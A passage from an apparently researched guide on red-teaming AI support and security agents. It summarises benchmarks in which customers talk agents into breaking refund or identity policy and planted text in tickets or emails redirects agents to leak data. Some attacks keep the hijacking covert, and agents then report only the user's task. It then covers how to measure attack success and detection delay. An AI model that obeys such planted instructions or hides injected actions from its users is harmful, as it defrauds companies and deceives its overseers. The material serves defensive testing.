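The agent broke its own policy in about two in five runs even without a clever tactic, and CRAFT's planning raised that rate by 27.5 percentage points to 70.0%. A company that saw only the higher figure might buy protection against manipulation, although its first problem was that the agent couldn't apply the refund rules.

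Much of CRAFT's advantage came from knowing the policy. Its success rate fell to 55.0% without the first role and to 46.6% without the second. Removing the third lowered it by only 2.5 points, a difference of two runs out of 80 that could be due to chance.

The shop's identity rule was much harder to break. CRAFT got GPT-4o to skip the check in 2.5% of runs and Qwen2.5 70B, the weakest agent in the study, to skip it in 31.7%. One likely reason is that whether a customer has passed the check is less open to argument than whether their reason qualifies.

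Repeated attempts help the attacker in both settings. With four attempts per scenario, CRAFT beat GPT-4o at least once in 85% of the airline scenarios and Qwen at least once in 46.7% of the shop scenarios. A customer who can open a new chat after every refusal can easily make these extra attempts.

A newer study, *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026), used more recent models and a less informed attacker. The agent works in a simulated shop, with 33 tools and a policy that explicitly forbids what the attacker wants. The attacker, played by GPT-5.6 Sol, sees neither the policy nor the tools. It has a cover story and a series of tactics to try as the agent resists, such as pleading urgency, claiming that an earlier agent approved the request, or demanding a manager. The study covers 17 kinds of attack, each in nine versions with different customers and orders.

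Its failure rates include more than successful fraud. The agent fails if it calls a forbidden tool or if the shop's records don't end up in the correct state. After trying every tactic, the customer asks for something the policy allows, if such an option exists, and an agent that refuses this also fails. The rates therefore overstate how often the attacker succeeded, and they aren't comparable with CRAFT's.

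| Agent | Failure rate, no set tactics | Failure rate, cover story and tactics | Failure rate, same tactics after an honest request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12% | 28% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22% | 36% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 34% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17% | 42% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29% | 47% | 64% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 23% | 48% | 64% |

In the last column, the customer begins with a legitimate request, for example naming an approved person to collect an order. After the agent handles this, the customer starts an unrelated attack, such as asking the agent to reissue a gift-card balance to a new email address. The first request does not authorize the second, but the average failure rate rose by 17 points, to 56%.

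Hashemi Rad and colleagues attribute the rise to trust built up by the honest request, though "trust" may be too human a word for what happens inside the model. They ruled out two simpler explanations, that long conversations make agents more likely to fail and that the agent had lost track of the policy. To test the first, they spread the ordinary attack over more and shorter messages on two of the models, so that the conversation was about as long as one with an honest request first. The failure rate was 39.9%, compared with 57.2% after the honest request. To test the second, they sent the policy again just before the attack, which made almost no difference on the two models they tested. A red team that opens every conversation with the attack will probably underestimate what a patient fraudster could do.

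Banking agents face a further difficulty, because the safety of a request can depend on what the caller said earlier. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) simulates a bank whose support agent has 17 tools and 698 internal policy documents. The agent can reset a card's PIN, lift a freeze, change contact details or transfer money. The researchers wrote attacks by hand for ten types of fraud, along with longer attacks that take several steps.

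In some scenarios, the request meets every condition except one, such as a cash-machine limit that the caller wants to exceed by $10. In others, the last request would be acceptable from a caller with a clean history. A caller might give the correct recovery code immediately after a near-miss guess, or ask to move money between two accounts in the same name after admitting that the money is someone else's payroll. A guardrail that examines each message or tool call separately is unlikely to catch these requests.

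The four agents that Pai and Xian tested stayed secure on between 49% and 65% of 107 tasks. The most common weaknesses were money mules, who move stolen money through accounts for others, and first-party fraud, in which customers lie about their own transactions. Each agent attempted each task only once, so small differences between agents mean little. An agent could also stop the fraud and still fail the task by missing the warning sign or giving the wrong reason when it handed the case to a person, so some failures lost the fictional bank no money.

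### Hijacking the support agent through what it reads

An honest employee might also ask the support agent to work through a queue of tickets, one of which contains an outsider's instructions. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tested attacks of this kind in simulated versions of 24 business applications, including Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and the customer-support platforms Zendesk and Intercom.

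Their attacks avoid telling the agent to ignore its instructions. They exploit details that the user left open, in three main ways:

- The agent summarises a document and copies the attacker's link into the summary, where the user sees it as recommended reading.
- The user asks the agent to send something without naming a recipient, and the planted text supplies one.
- The agent writes to the right person but includes wording that the attacker chose.

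In one scenario, the user asks the agent to update the note on a customer's account and email a summary to the account owner. The note already contains what looks like an audit entry redirecting such summaries to a compliance address. The address belongs to the attacker, and the agent sends the summary there.

A language model writes the planted text for each scenario. If the attack fails, a second model explains why and the first tries again, up to five times. With no guardrail, attacks succeeded in 32% of the 215 scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 64% to 73% against three GPT-5.4 models, and 79% to 81% against three Gemini models. About 65% of the successful attacks worked on the first attempt.

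Dingeto and Leeney call these rates upper bounds. They kept only scenarios in which an attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 had at least partly worked during development, and they counted partial successes in the results. Attacks worked on Haiku in 79.5% of scenarios, 47 points more than on Sonnet, a model from the same company. The researchers credit Sonnet's safety training. Sonnet is probably more resistant, but choosing scenarios that Haiku had already failed will exaggerate the gap.

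The top of the range, an overall rate of 81% for Gemini 3 Flash, also needs some caution because the model's rate never exceeds 73% in a breakdown covering 12 of the applications. The breakdown may come from an earlier run, since the researchers had to repeat many of that model's tests after a technical fault.

Intercom, also in that breakdown, is the closest match to this section's support agent. Attacks there succeeded in one to three of eight scenarios, depending on the model. That is far below the overall rates, but eight scenarios are too few to show that support platforms are safer.

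Precise user instructions protected strongly against some attacks. When the user told the agent to update only a ticket's description, the agent followed planted text and changed other fields in at most 2% of cases. Ma and colleagues similarly found that loosely worded tasks are easier to hijack.

Connecting an agent to more applications gives an attacker more ways to exploit what it reads. In 50 further scenarios, the attacker planted text in one application to trigger an action in another, such as text in a ticket to make the agent send an email. These attacks succeeded against Haiku in 68% of cases.

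Researchers have also found such flaws in deployed products. Dingeto and Leeney cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security group Aim Labs disclosed in 2025. A malicious email could make Copilot leak a user's data without the user doing anything. A year earlier, Michael Bargury showed at the Black Hat security conference that a poisoned document could make Copilot use its search tools to extract credentials from a company. Copilot is an office assistant, but support agents that read email also take in text from strangers.

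A hijacked agent can leak different data depending on how the attacker asks for it. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei et al., 2025) describes attacks on a simulated banking agent. Requests planted in data the agent read told it to email the attacker personal details it had seen while working for the user. Across 16 tasks, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time against most of the six models. On a broader set of 48 tasks, tested only on GPT-4o, it succeeded about 15% of the time.

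Requests for the password alone failed every time against all but one of the models, but requests for other personal details succeeded in 93% of cases against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the attacker asked for a password and an account balance together, models often withheld the password but revealed the balance. Adding a second ordinary detail to the request made more of the models reveal the password too. All of these models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may protect a wider range of information.

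The agent in FraudBench's simulated bank verifies callers by checking two of four details on file. Even ordinary personal data leaked through one hijacked conversation could therefore help an attacker impersonate the victim in the next.

Alizadeh and colleagues also found that tasks involving account information or authentication leaked data more often than payment tasks. The agent is already collecting personal data in those tasks, so the attacker's request probably looks more like part of the job. Knowing the names of the user and the model raised the attacker's success rate slightly, from 12.7% to 16.8%.

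Most attempts to hijack an agent by email fail somewhere along the way. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, analysed data that Microsoft released from a public challenge in which participants tried to take over an email assistant protected by several defences. In the first phase they made 370,724 attempts:

| Stage reached | Share of all attempts |
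|---|---|
| The assistant retrieved the email | 97.7% |
| The email got past the defences | 50.6% |
| The assistant called a tool | 11.1% |
| The attack fully succeeded | 0.8% |

Half of the emails got past the defences, but only about one in five of those led to a tool call. Most of the tool calls did not do what the attacker needed, for instance because they sent the wrong content. Counting every email that got past the defences as a successful exploit would overstate the success rate roughly sixtyfold.

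The 0.8% still amounts to about 3,000 successful attacks, and sending another email takes little effort. If attempts succeeded independently at that rate, someone who sent 100 would have a 56% chance of at least one success. This estimate is rough, because one person's attempts tend to be similar and the participants presumably varied widely in skill.

### How the two agents differ

Both agents read text from strangers, but attackers learn more from each attempt on the support agent because they can read its replies and ask follow-up questions. A realistic red-team campaign should therefore allow long conversations and repeated attempts against the support agent. For the incident-response agent, it should assume less feedback but still allow many attempts, since an intruder can put different text in thousands of requests.

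Some of the harm is easy to reverse. An analyst can reconnect a wrongly isolated server or unblock a domain in minutes, although the company still bears the cost of the outage. Reopening a wrongly closed alert is just as easy, but the intruder keeps whatever they gained in the meantime. The support agent can take more actions that can't be undone. A company may be able to recover a card refund, but it is unlikely to recover a spent gift-card balance, and it can't take back a customer's address once an attacker has it. Staff can restore a changed email address, but by then the attacker may have used the new one to reset passwords elsewhere.

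People also notice some attacks much sooner than others. Staff will complain almost immediately if the incident-response agent isolates the payroll server, but they may notice nothing if it closes a genuine alert. Tsegai and colleagues warn that a closed alert may get no further review. Four of the five approaches they tested also retrieved fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one, which would leave a later reviewer less to work from. Similarly, a customer who loses access to an account will eventually contact the company, but one who talks the support agent into an undeserved refund won't, so the company has to find the loss in its own records.

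In the setting that Pandey and Bhujang studied, an intruder who plants instructions in a log can't alter the record once the logging system has stored it. The note forged to look like a colleague's therefore stays in the log even if the agent treated it as genuine, and a SOC can find the attack by searching for such notes, without relying on the agent's verdict.

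## Deciding whether an exploit succeeded

In its simplest form, the exploit success rate is one count divided by another:

exploit success rate = (G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₙ) ÷ n × 100%

Here n is the number of attack runs, and each G is 1 if the attacker achieved the goal in that run and 0 if not. The team has to decide what counts as achieving the goal and which runs to include, and either decision can change the result more than a guardrail does.

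### From planted text to harm

An indirect injection passes through five stages before it does damage:

1. Delivered: the test environment puts the text where the agent can find it.
2. Read: the agent opens the ticket or log record that contains it.
3. Attempted: the agent requests the tool call the attacker wants.
4. Executed: the software carries out the call, unless a guardrail or an error stops it.
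5. Harmful effect: the attacker gets the intended result. A refund call can execute and still do no harm if the payment system rejects it.

In a hypothetical test, a team plants false refund claims in 50 tickets and records how far each one gets.

| Stage | Runs that reached it | Share of all 50 runs | Share of the 40 runs in which the agent read the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 46 | 92% | |
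| Read | 40 | 80% | 100% |
| Attempted | 14 | 28% | 35% |
| Executed | 11 | 22% | 28% |
| Harmful effect | 8 | 16% | 20% |

This test's success rate ranges from 16% to 35%, depending on what counts as success. The headline figure should count harmful effects, since those are what the company wants to prevent, but attempted calls are worth reporting too. If a guardrail blocks all 14 requests for a false refund, the success rate is zero, but the company is relying entirely on the guardrail. If the agent never requested the refund, the rate would also be zero, and the company would have much less to worry about.

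The right denominator for an attack success rate depends on what is being compared. When Anthropic tested its models as browser agents in late 2025, it divided the number of successful attacks by the number each model encountered. This is a fair way to compare models because a model gets no credit for resisting planted text it never reached.

Dividing by the number of tickets read can hide the effect of a guardrail. Suppose the company in the hypothetical test installs a filter that keeps the agent from reading 30 of the 40 poisoned tickets, and the attack works on 2 of the remaining 10. Successes drop from eight to two, but the success rate among tickets read stays at 20%. Among the 46 delivered tickets, it falls from 17% to 4%. A before-and-after comparison should therefore divide by all the runs in which the environment delivered the text. The four failed deliveries are faults in the test,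 so the team should repair those scenarios and rerun them with and without the filter.

Attacks meant to make an agent ignore a real alert need an extra check. In the triage experiment by Tsegai and colleagues, agents wrongly closed many genuine alerts even when no attacker was trying to influence them. A red team that plants text to get an alert closed should therefore also run the scenario without the text. If the agent closes the alert either way, the injection did not cause the closure.

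### The *Silent Failures* audit

A faulty test can go unnoticed because its results look reasonable. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) audited an indirect-injection benchmark, which the paper doesn't name, and found four defects.

The benchmark's most basic defect was that 39 of its 43 attack texts never reached the agent. The software inserted an attack text only if a written description of its location matched one of four phrases built into the program. Otherwise, it inserted nothing and gave no warning. The benchmark still ran all 43 scenarios and counted each as an attack.

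The benchmark also scored success by the name of the tool. If the attacker wanted the agent to query a database, any database query counted as a successful attack, even one the user had asked for. Under that rule, a support agent that ignored a poisoned ticket and paid a genuine refund would count as compromised. Shaw scored 258 recorded attack runs from two models in two ways. By tool name alone, the attacks succeeded in 56 runs (21.7%). When the score also depended on the arguments (the details the agent filled in, such as the recipient's address), they succeeded in 3 (1.2%).

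The benchmark's false rejection rate was also wrong. All scenarios shared a few emails, files and a single database table, so many legitimate tasks failed because a file didn't exist, and the benchmark counted these failures as false rejections by the guardrail. The error was evident because agents with no guardrail also had a high false rejection rate, when they had no guardrail to reject anything. Shaw's own formula only partly fixes this, because it still counts every unfinished legitimate task as a false rejection. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of OpenAI's 2026 models, therefore scores 7.7% with no guardrail. A red team can avoid the problem by running the legitimate tasks with and without the guardrail and attributing only the difference to the guardrail.

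Finally, the benchmark saved only overall percentages, not what the agent did in each run, so nobody could have found the other three defects from its published results.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had an attack success rate of 62.8% on the old benchmark. In Shaw's rebuilt version, it followed none of the 43 attacks, although it read the injected text in 41 of them. It was capable of the work, since it completed the legitimate part of the attack scenarios 72% of the time.

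This drop is harder to interpret than the one from 21.7% to 1.2%, because the attacks changed along with the scoring. The old benchmark mostly exposed the model to one crude injected text in the shared environment, while the new one used subtler, multi-step attacks. Llama may really have followed the crude text in some of the old runs. Shaw accepts that resisting the new attacks doesn't imply resisting cruder ones, and claims only that the reported vulnerability doesn't appear in a valid test.

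Shaw's remedy is to build software that refuses to run a faulty scenario. Each scenario has its own mailbox, files and database, and gives the exact address of the injected text. The software rejects the whole set before any run if it finds one of these faults:

- The address of the injected text doesn't exist.
- The text sits somewhere the legitimate task would never lead the agent to read.
- The attacker's goal requires a tool or database column that doesn't exist.
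- The legitimate task is impossible in the environment provided.

An attack counts as successful only if a single executed call uses both the targeted tool and the attacker's arguments. The software saves every call with its arguments, its result and any guardrail that blocked it. A team that later finds a scoring mistake can use this record to rescore old runs without repeating them.

Shaw also gives each model ten trivial tool tasks before testing its security. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B failed all ten because it wrote ordinary text instead of tool calls. Shaw rightly calls its security unmeasurable, because if it didn't issue a false refund, that would show only that it can't issue refunds.

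The audit has one author and covers one benchmark, so it doesn't show how common these defects are elsewhere. The rebuilt version has only five tools and 43 attack scenarios, which Shaw acknowledges is too few to tell guardrails apart on a model that resists nearly every attack. The attacks are fixed and don't adapt to a guardrail. Shaw has also held back the full set of attacks until the final version of the paper appears, so outsiders can't yet check the whole audit. But the finding about tool names needs little outside support, because it comes from scoring the same recordings in two ways, and any team can do the same with its own logs.

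### Rules and judges

A rule is the best way to score most attacks on the two example agents. It can check the arguments of a tool call or the state of the system afterwards, such as whether the payment ledger shows a refund on an order that didn't qualify for one. Rules take little compute and give the same answer every time. The system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's July 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a browser test that scores injections this way, with a program in each test environment that checks whether the attack worked.

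A rule catches only what its author anticipated. In one of Shaw's scenarios, a hidden comment in a checklist tells the agent to look up suppliers' bank details and email them to the attacker. The rule checks for an email to the attacker's domain, so an agent that looked up the bank details and then stopped would pass, though a SOC would want to know about the lookup.

Some questions, such as whether a summary plays down an intrusion, depend on the meaning of a text, so a keyword rule can't answer them reliably. Researchers often use another language model as a judge instead. The judge receives the relevant text and a written standard, and returns a label.

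An LLM judge's verdicts need checking against human labels. In *Will the User Ever Know?*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) used GPT-4o to judge whether an agent's final reply revealed that an attack had taken place. They had two people label 500 of the same replies and settle disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o labeled 198 of these replies as hiding the attack, the two people labeled 201, and a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, labeled 214.

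Those totals are reassuring but don't show how often GPT-4o mislabelled individual replies. It could have mislabelled 30 replies in one direction and 33 in the other and still reached 198. A red team should compare the labels one by one and calculate sensitivity, the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and specificity, the share of real failures that it labels as failures.

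### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

With these two figures, a team can estimate the true success rate from the rate the judge reports. The judge's successes are a mixture of real ones it caught and failures it mislabelled:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

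Suppose the judge labels 10% of runs as successes, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The true success rate is then (0.10 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85, or 5.9%. In 1,000 runs, the judge would catch about 53 of the 59 real successes and mislabel about 47 of the 941 failures as successes. Nearly half of the successes it reports would be wrong, even though about 95% of its labels are right, because failures far outnumber successes.

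The same errors can make a guardrail look less effective than it is. If the observed success rate falls from 10% to 7% when the company adds a guardrail, the apparent reduction is 30%. After correction, the rate falls from 5.9% to 2.4%, a reduction of 60%. The number of false positives barely changes, so they make up a larger share of recorded successes as real successes become rarer.

This correction is only as accurate as the estimates it uses. With the same observed 10%, a specificity of 0.93 would give a true rate of 3.6%, while 0.97 would give 8.0%. Checking 100 failed attacks by hand isn't enough to reliably tell those two specificities apart. An estimated rate below zero means the specificity is too low or the sample is too small. The team should also measure the judge's errors separately for each configuration, since a guardrail can change the text being judged. For example, the judge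 might mistake a guardrail's warning about a refund for confirmation that the agent paid it.

When successes are rare, it is often easier for a person to review every run the judge flags, which removes the false positives. The team then needs to review only a sample of the unflagged runs to estimate how many successes the judge missed.

### Success over repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeded with probability p and didn't depend on the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

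1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If attempts were independent, a 5% chance of success per attempt would give a 40% chance of at least one success after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. But real attempts are correlated. An agent that resists one text in a given scenario will probably resist similar texts, and some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. In the extreme case, if an attack always works in one scenario out of 20 and never in the rest, the success rate is 5% after one attempt and still 5% after 100.

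Measured results fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from the security firm Gray Swan for a model released in 2025. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within 10 and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two rates would have been 38% and 99%, so the formula is close for 10 attempts but far too high for 100.

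Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 shows similar curves for newer models. Gray Swan, the British and American government AI testing institutes and several developers built the benchmark, which uses 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. The last column below applies the independence formula to the single-attempt rate.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Success within 15 attempts | Within 15 if attempts were independent |
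|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

Anthropic has an interest in this comparison. The benchmark's attacks are fixed, so the figures are weak evidence of how the models would fare against an attacker who adapts to them. Anthropic's models ran without additional safeguards, while the others ran as their developers offer them to the public, possibly with safeguards.

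In two further tests, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning and no safeguards, it succeeded in 0.56% of attempts when the agent was writing software and 0.54% when the agent was operating a computer through the screen. The coding successes came from 13 of 40 scenarios, while the computer-use successes all came from 1 of 14. A company with the coding result has weaknesses in many places, but one with the computer-use result may be able to fix most of what the test found by changing a single workflow.

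Adding a safeguard can move the two measures in opposite directions. When Anthropic added a detector for injected text to Claude Mythos 5 in the coding test, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. Chance could explain both changes, but a team that reported only one would still give a misleading picture.

If the attempts are interchangeable, a team can work out the whole curve from one set of runs. For a scenario with n attempts and c successes, the chance that k attempts picked at random include a success is:

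1 − (ways to choose k from the n − c failures) ÷ (ways to choose k from all n)

The team calculates the chance of at least one success within 10 attempts for each scenario, then averages the results. In the computer-use test, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts succeeded, which is about 15 successes, all in the same scenario. The chance of success within 10 attempts is about 55% in that scenario and zero in the other 13, so the average is about 4%. This calculation doesn't work if the attacker learns as it goes, because later attempts are then more likely to succeed than earlier ones. In that case, the team has to run several fresh campaigns and record when the first success came in each.

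Not all developers publish curves like these. According to a comparison by VentureBeat in spring 2026, Anthropic gave injection success rates for several numbers of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score and Google gave none. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's average success rates for indirect attacks as 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, and warns that these are shares of attempts, not the probability of a breach. Sol is the most vulnerable of the three in OpenAI's figures but the least vulnerable in Anthropic's table, at 20.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. The two companies used different attacks and counted differently, so both rankings could be right. A SOC choosing among these models would learn more by testing them in its own scenarios.

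Whether an attack succeeds depends as much on the kind of work the agent does as on the model. VentureBeat also reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Without safeguards, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through the screen, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

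### Severity

A success rate counts a £10 refund and a stolen account equally. One way to reflect the difference is to give each scenario a weight, then divide the total weight of the successful attacks by the total weight of all attacks attempted.

Suppose a team tests 30 attempts to obtain a false refund, each with a weight of 1, and 10 attempts to make a fraudulent email change, each with a weight of 5. With a guardrail, successful refunds fall from nine to one, while successful email changes stay at three.

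| | Without guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 12 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Plain success rate | 30% | 10% |
| Weighted success rate | 30% (24 of 80) | 20% (16 of 80) |

The guardrail stopped most of the refunds and none of the account takeovers. The unweighted success rate fell by two-thirds and the weighted rate by one-third.

Weights are a matter of judgement, and a team that sets them after seeing the results can make almost any guardrail look good. Teams should therefore set weights before the first run and publish the unweighted counts for each goal alongside the weighted rate. Some teams may prefer to test only serious attacks and skip weights. The benchmark in Anthropic's system card does roughly this, since its scenarios all involve irreversible harm such as leaked private data, destroyed data or an unintended payment.

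Weighting attacks by immediate loss would underrate some of them. Dehghantanha separates outcomes, which do damage directly, from enablers, which give the attacker more power to use later. Fraud and data theft are outcomes, while gaining extra privileges or lasting access is an enabler. Closing a genuine alert does no immediate damage, but it may give an intruder another week inside the network. A sensible weight would reflect what the intruder could do in that week.

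### Utility under attack

A red team should also record whether the agent finished its legitimate task. Shaw credits AgentDojo, released in 2024, with the practice of scoring security and usefulness together. Chen and colleagues describe its three measures: benign utility, the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack; utility under attack, the share it completes when injected text is present; and the attack success rate.

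Utility under attack measures whether the agent still does its job during an attack. If a guardrail stops an injected refund, the attack success rate is zero whether the agent still answers the customer or the guardrail shuts it down. In the first case the company loses nothing, but in the second, anyone who can file a ticket can halt customer support.

Injections often disrupt legitimate work, but not always. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 48.5% of user tasks with no attack and 27.1% under the most successful fixed attack. When the researchers trained their attacker to preserve the user's task as well as achieve its own goal, however, GPT-5-nano completed 90.2% of tasks under attack, up from 80.4% without one. Selection probably explains part of that rise, because the attacker had up to 260 attempts and stopped once it found a text that achieved both aims.

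High utility under attack is a good result only if the attack failed. The team should count the runs in which the attack succeeded and the agent also completed the user's task, because those users have the least reason to report a problem.

### Whether the user finds out

Lee and colleagues call a successful attack overt if the agent's final reply mentions the injected action, and covert if the reply gives no sign of it. In an overt success, an analyst who asked for a summary of an alert might read that the agent also reset a password, and realise that something is wrong. Every success is one or the other, so the overt and covert rates add up to the attack success rate.

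One study tested five kinds of injection on all 949 of AgentDojo's pairs of user tasks and attacker goals, using four models. One attack, which imitates the markers that separate turns in a conversation, succeeded in 32.1% of cases on Llama 3.3 70B but was covert in only 2.6%. In most of the successful attacks, the agent told the user what it had done.

To find out why, Lee and colleagues examined 2,087 successful attacks. In 71% of the overt successes, the agent replied right after the injected action, while in 68% of the covert ones it went back to the user's task first. They attribute this difference to the tendency of agents of this type to report whatever they did last.

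They then wrote an attack that steers the agent back to the user's task once it has carried out the injected action. With no guardrail, most successes became covert on three of the four models:

| Model | Attack success rate | Covert success rate | Covert share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% | 38.5% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 23.8% | 73% |
| Qwen3 235B | 55.4% | 36.0% | 65% |
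| GPT-4o-mini | 38.5% | 17.9% | 47% |

Adding only the steering text to the attack that imitates conversation markers raised its covert rate on Llama from 2.6% to 26.3%, while its overall success rate rose only from 32.1% to 37.5%. This is good evidence that the order of the agent's actions affects what it reports. The result also held on a second benchmark with the same Llama model, where 161 of the 213 successful attacks that used the steering text were covert, compared with none of the 250 that imitated conversation markers.

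These four models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may disclose more. But when Shaw tested the newer GPT-5.6 Terra without a guardrail, one attack succeeded and the agent reported only that it had completed the user's task.

The "covert" label also describes only the final reply, but users may have other clues. Under the steering attack, Qwen3 completed 35% of user tasks, compared with 90% without an attack, so many users would have received poor or unfinished work and might have looked into it. Conversely, Lee and colleagues count a success as overt even if the reply only mentions an account number the user never supplied, which a busy analyst could easily overlook.

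If a customer talks the support agent into an undeserved refund, the agent's reply goes to the attacker, so even an honest account of the payment warns nobody at the company. A red team should therefore record separately whether the agent told the customer about the refund and whether it told staff. Either way, the payment system's log will contain the refund, and the SOC can write a detection rule for that log that doesn't depend on what the agent says.

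## Measuring detection delay

When the support agent pays a false refund, the payment system logs it at once, but the company can't act on the record until something draws attention to it. Detection delay has so far meant the time from the first unauthorised action to the first alert that identifies it. Other researchers start or stop timing at different points, so their figures can differ widely even for the same attack. Dehghantanha's proposed metrics don't include detection delay, so a red team has to write its own definition.

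### Where the clock starts and stops

Suppose that in the refund attack described earlier, the payment log recorded the refund as it went through and an analyst confirmed the alert three minutes after it fired. The delay then depends on the two points chosen:

| Clock starts when | Refund logged (10:03) | Alert fires (10:15) | Analyst confirms (10:18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ticket arrives (10:00) | 3 minutes | 15 minutes | 18 minutes |
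| The agent reads it (10:02) | 1 minute | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| The refund takes effect (10:03) | 0 minutes | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |

The arrival of planted text is a poor starting point for measuring detection delay because an intruder's message might sit in a log for a week before an agent opens the record. Counting that week would make the SOC look slow over a period when the agent did nothing wrong.

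Measuring the delay from when the agent reads the injected text is more sensible, but the agent may not yet have decided to follow the injection. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) reran agents many times from just after they read the injected text. The outcome was fixed at reading if every rerun ended the same way; otherwise, part of the decision came later. Across seven models, letting the agent reason before acting moved part of the decision into the reasoning. Monitoring only the moment of reading therefore can't always predict whether an attack will succeed.

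The gap between reading and acting is still worth recording because it is the time available to stop the attack before it does anything. *CoDeL* (2026), a study of defences against indirect injection, measures this gap in turns. The start is known exactly because the test software inserts the injected text. To judge the end, a language model compares the attacked run with a clean run of the same task and picks the first action that appears only in the attacked run. A failed attack has no such action, so the gap is undefined.

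In a refund attack, the first unauthorised call and the first harm usually coincide, but they don't when the attacker changes an email address. Suppose the address changes at 10:03, an alert fires at 10:15 and the attacker uses the new address to take over the account at 10:40. The detection delay is 12 minutes if measured from the address change, but minus 25 minutes if measured from the takeover. The 12-minute figure better describes how the monitor performed.

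Some attacks have no clear starting point. *DriftNet* (2026) points out that a single number can't represent an agent that obeyed an injected instruction for two steps and then recovered, or one that obeyed only after several harmless steps. Its detector for injected agents therefore labels every step. A red team can do the same and measure the delay from the first step labelled unauthorised.

Measured detection delay depends on both when the clock starts and when it stops. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) reports that a SOC system took a median of 6.33 seconds from the first warning sign to put an explained recommendation on the analyst's screen. This figure excludes any time an attack went unnoticed before producing that sign.

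Systems that read logs in batches add to detection delay. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026), language models analysed logs in five-minute windows, and the slowest model took just under two minutes per window. A verdict on an event at the start of a window could therefore take almost seven minutes, whereas the main exploitation in the attack took 60 seconds.

### Seconds and steps

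A team can also count delay in agent steps, where one step is usually a tool call and its result. Wall-clock time is the right measure when the damage depends on events outside the agent, such as how long an attacker controls a customer's account or how quickly a SOC responds. Steps are better for comparing monitors on recorded runs, because hardware speed doesn't affect the step count.

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports how long AI agents took to exploit a deliberately weak system, both in steps and in seconds. Four models all reached their first exploit between the fourth and sixth steps, after about 30 seconds. Model computation and the opening network scans took up most of that time, so a faster model would take less time but the same number of steps. According to the study, 30 seconds should not be treated as a general property of AI attackers.

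*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) notes that a monitor needs timestamps to enforce any limit on how old information may be. For example, a monitor that counts only steps can't tell when a manager's approval for a refund has expired after ten minutes. Step counts also leave out the time an agent spends waiting for its next ticket, during which an attacker who has already changed an email address can keep working.

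The monitor also takes time to run. *AgentWatcher* (2026) describes an injection detector that takes around 10 seconds per check. An agent that acts every two seconds would complete about five more actions during a check unless the software made it wait. The paper recommends running the detector only before high-risk calls, which for the support agent might mean refunds and email changes but not order lookups.

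### What to record

Nie and colleagues complain that researchers often assess security agents in ways that nobody can compare. A team that saves the following for each run can at least recalculate its delays under someone else's definition:

- The times at which the text was planted and read, each call was requested and took effect, each alert fired and a person confirmed it. All the clocks must agree. If the alerting system's clock runs two minutes slow, an alert one minute after a refund will appear to come a minute before it.
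- The arguments and result of every tool call, including calls that failed.
- An identifier for every alert, with the rule that triggered it.
- A link from each alert to the attack that caused it.

Logs can easily miss failed tool calls. *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) describes a logging script for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that ran only after successful tool calls, so it would never have recorded a failed command. Failed calls may be the first sign of an attack, since an agent that follows injected instructions may try actions its permissions don't allow.

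Counting the next alert as the detection, without linking it to the attack, is a more serious mistake. An enterprise with 3,000 alerts a day gets one about every 29 seconds, so a team that did this would measure a delay of under a minute for almost any attack, even if the SOC had noticed nothing. One remedy is to use an order number or hostname that appears in only one run, and to count an alert only if it names that order or host, or the agent's session.

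When several agents pass work to one another, even accurate clocks may not show which action led to which. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) uses vector clocks to address this problem. Each agent counts the events it knows about from every agent and attaches those counts to its messages. If an agent isolates a server before any message about a poisoned ticket has reached it, the counts will show that the ticket can't have influenced that decision through the other agents.

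### Speed and false alarms

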